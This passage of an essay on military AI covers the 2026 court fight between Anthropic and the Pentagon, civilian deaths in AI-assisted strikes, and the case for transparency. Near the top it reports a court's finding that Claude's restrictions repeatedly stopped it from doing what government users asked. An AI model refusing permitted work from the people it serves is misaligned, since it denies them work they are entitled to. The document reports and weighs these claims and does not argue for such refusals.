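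The appeals court's majority said in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that Anthropic and the Pentagon had disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an operation already under way. The California court, however, had found that one well-known refusal involved a civilian health agency using the ordinary commercial model, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection to the operation.

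The two rulings conflict less than they seem to over the danger from Claude. Anthropic may be unable to switch off a model it has delivered, but the model may still refuse a task because of its training. The courts disagree more sharply about the Pentagon's motive.

The appeals court split two to one, and Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, had already criticised Hegseth's decision at the May hearing. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, since it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The appeals ruling still stood in November.

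The democratic argument for the Pentagon's position is that voters elect a president to command the armed forces, and nobody elected Amodei. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, also argues that a military cannot plan around a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of a vital tool. But the Pentagon could have bought from another supplier without trying to cut his company off from every military contractor. Congress had also set few rules for military AI, so "any lawful use" left most of the choice to the officials buying it.

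The dispute shows that a supplier can guarantee little about how its AI is used. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to enforce its two limits, so the outer black box was closed even to the company. The public learned this because a lawsuit forced both sides to produce evidence. It also learned about a demand that might otherwise have stayed in confidential contract talks.

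That knowledge has not yet restored either limit. In 2025, Patel doubted that technology companies would act as a check on security agencies, and Anthropic, the one company that tried, lost its government business. Anthropic warns in its petition for a rehearing that the ruling exposes other companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

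### Does exposure save civilian lives?

The best evidence from defence that transparency might reduce risk comes from a strike with no known link to AI. On 29 August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon's top general called it a "righteous strike". The New York Times then traced the movements that day of the driver it had targeted, and showed that he was an aid worker who had been carrying water containers. A week later the Pentagon admitted that the strike was a mistake.

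That investigation, and the paper's later reports on more than a thousand other cases, led the Pentagon to adopt a plan in 2022 for reducing civilian harm, with new staff to advise commanders and investigate deaths. In 2025 the Pentagon under Hegseth moved to dismantle much of the plan. The reforms lasted about as long as their supporters stayed in office, and researchers had too little time and data to learn whether the reforms saved lives.

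AI has made such investigations harder, because a reporter who visits a bomb site and interviews witnesses cannot learn from them what a computer recommended. The Washington Post reported in March 2026 that Maven, with Claude built into it, had suggested hundreds of targets for American strikes on Iran. On the first day of those strikes, 28 February, a missile hit a girls' school in the town of Minab. Iranian officials said that well over 100 people had died, most of them children. According to the New York Times, a preliminary military inquiry found that American forces were responsible and had used outdated information about the site. These reports did not establish whether AI had helped to select the school.

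Military officers can reply that caution also causes deaths. In January 2024 a drone killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan whose defences failed to stop it. If better software could have identified the drone sooner, each month spent reviewing that software would have left soldiers at greater risk. The 2023 directive partly addresses this by exempting some systems that defend bases and vehicles from its senior review. More accurate targeting could also spare civilians, and publishing a system's weaknesses could help an enemy hide among civilians.

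Nobody can weigh these claims properly because no army publishes how many of its strikes relied on AI, how often people rejected the AI's suggestions, or how many civilians died in strikes with and without it. Researchers cannot say whether AI has made war more or less deadly for civilians, or whether any form of oversight has changed that. The incident reports in the Senate's bill would give Congress a small part of this information. An army could also publish yearly totals after a delay, which would give an enemy very little help in defeating its weapons.
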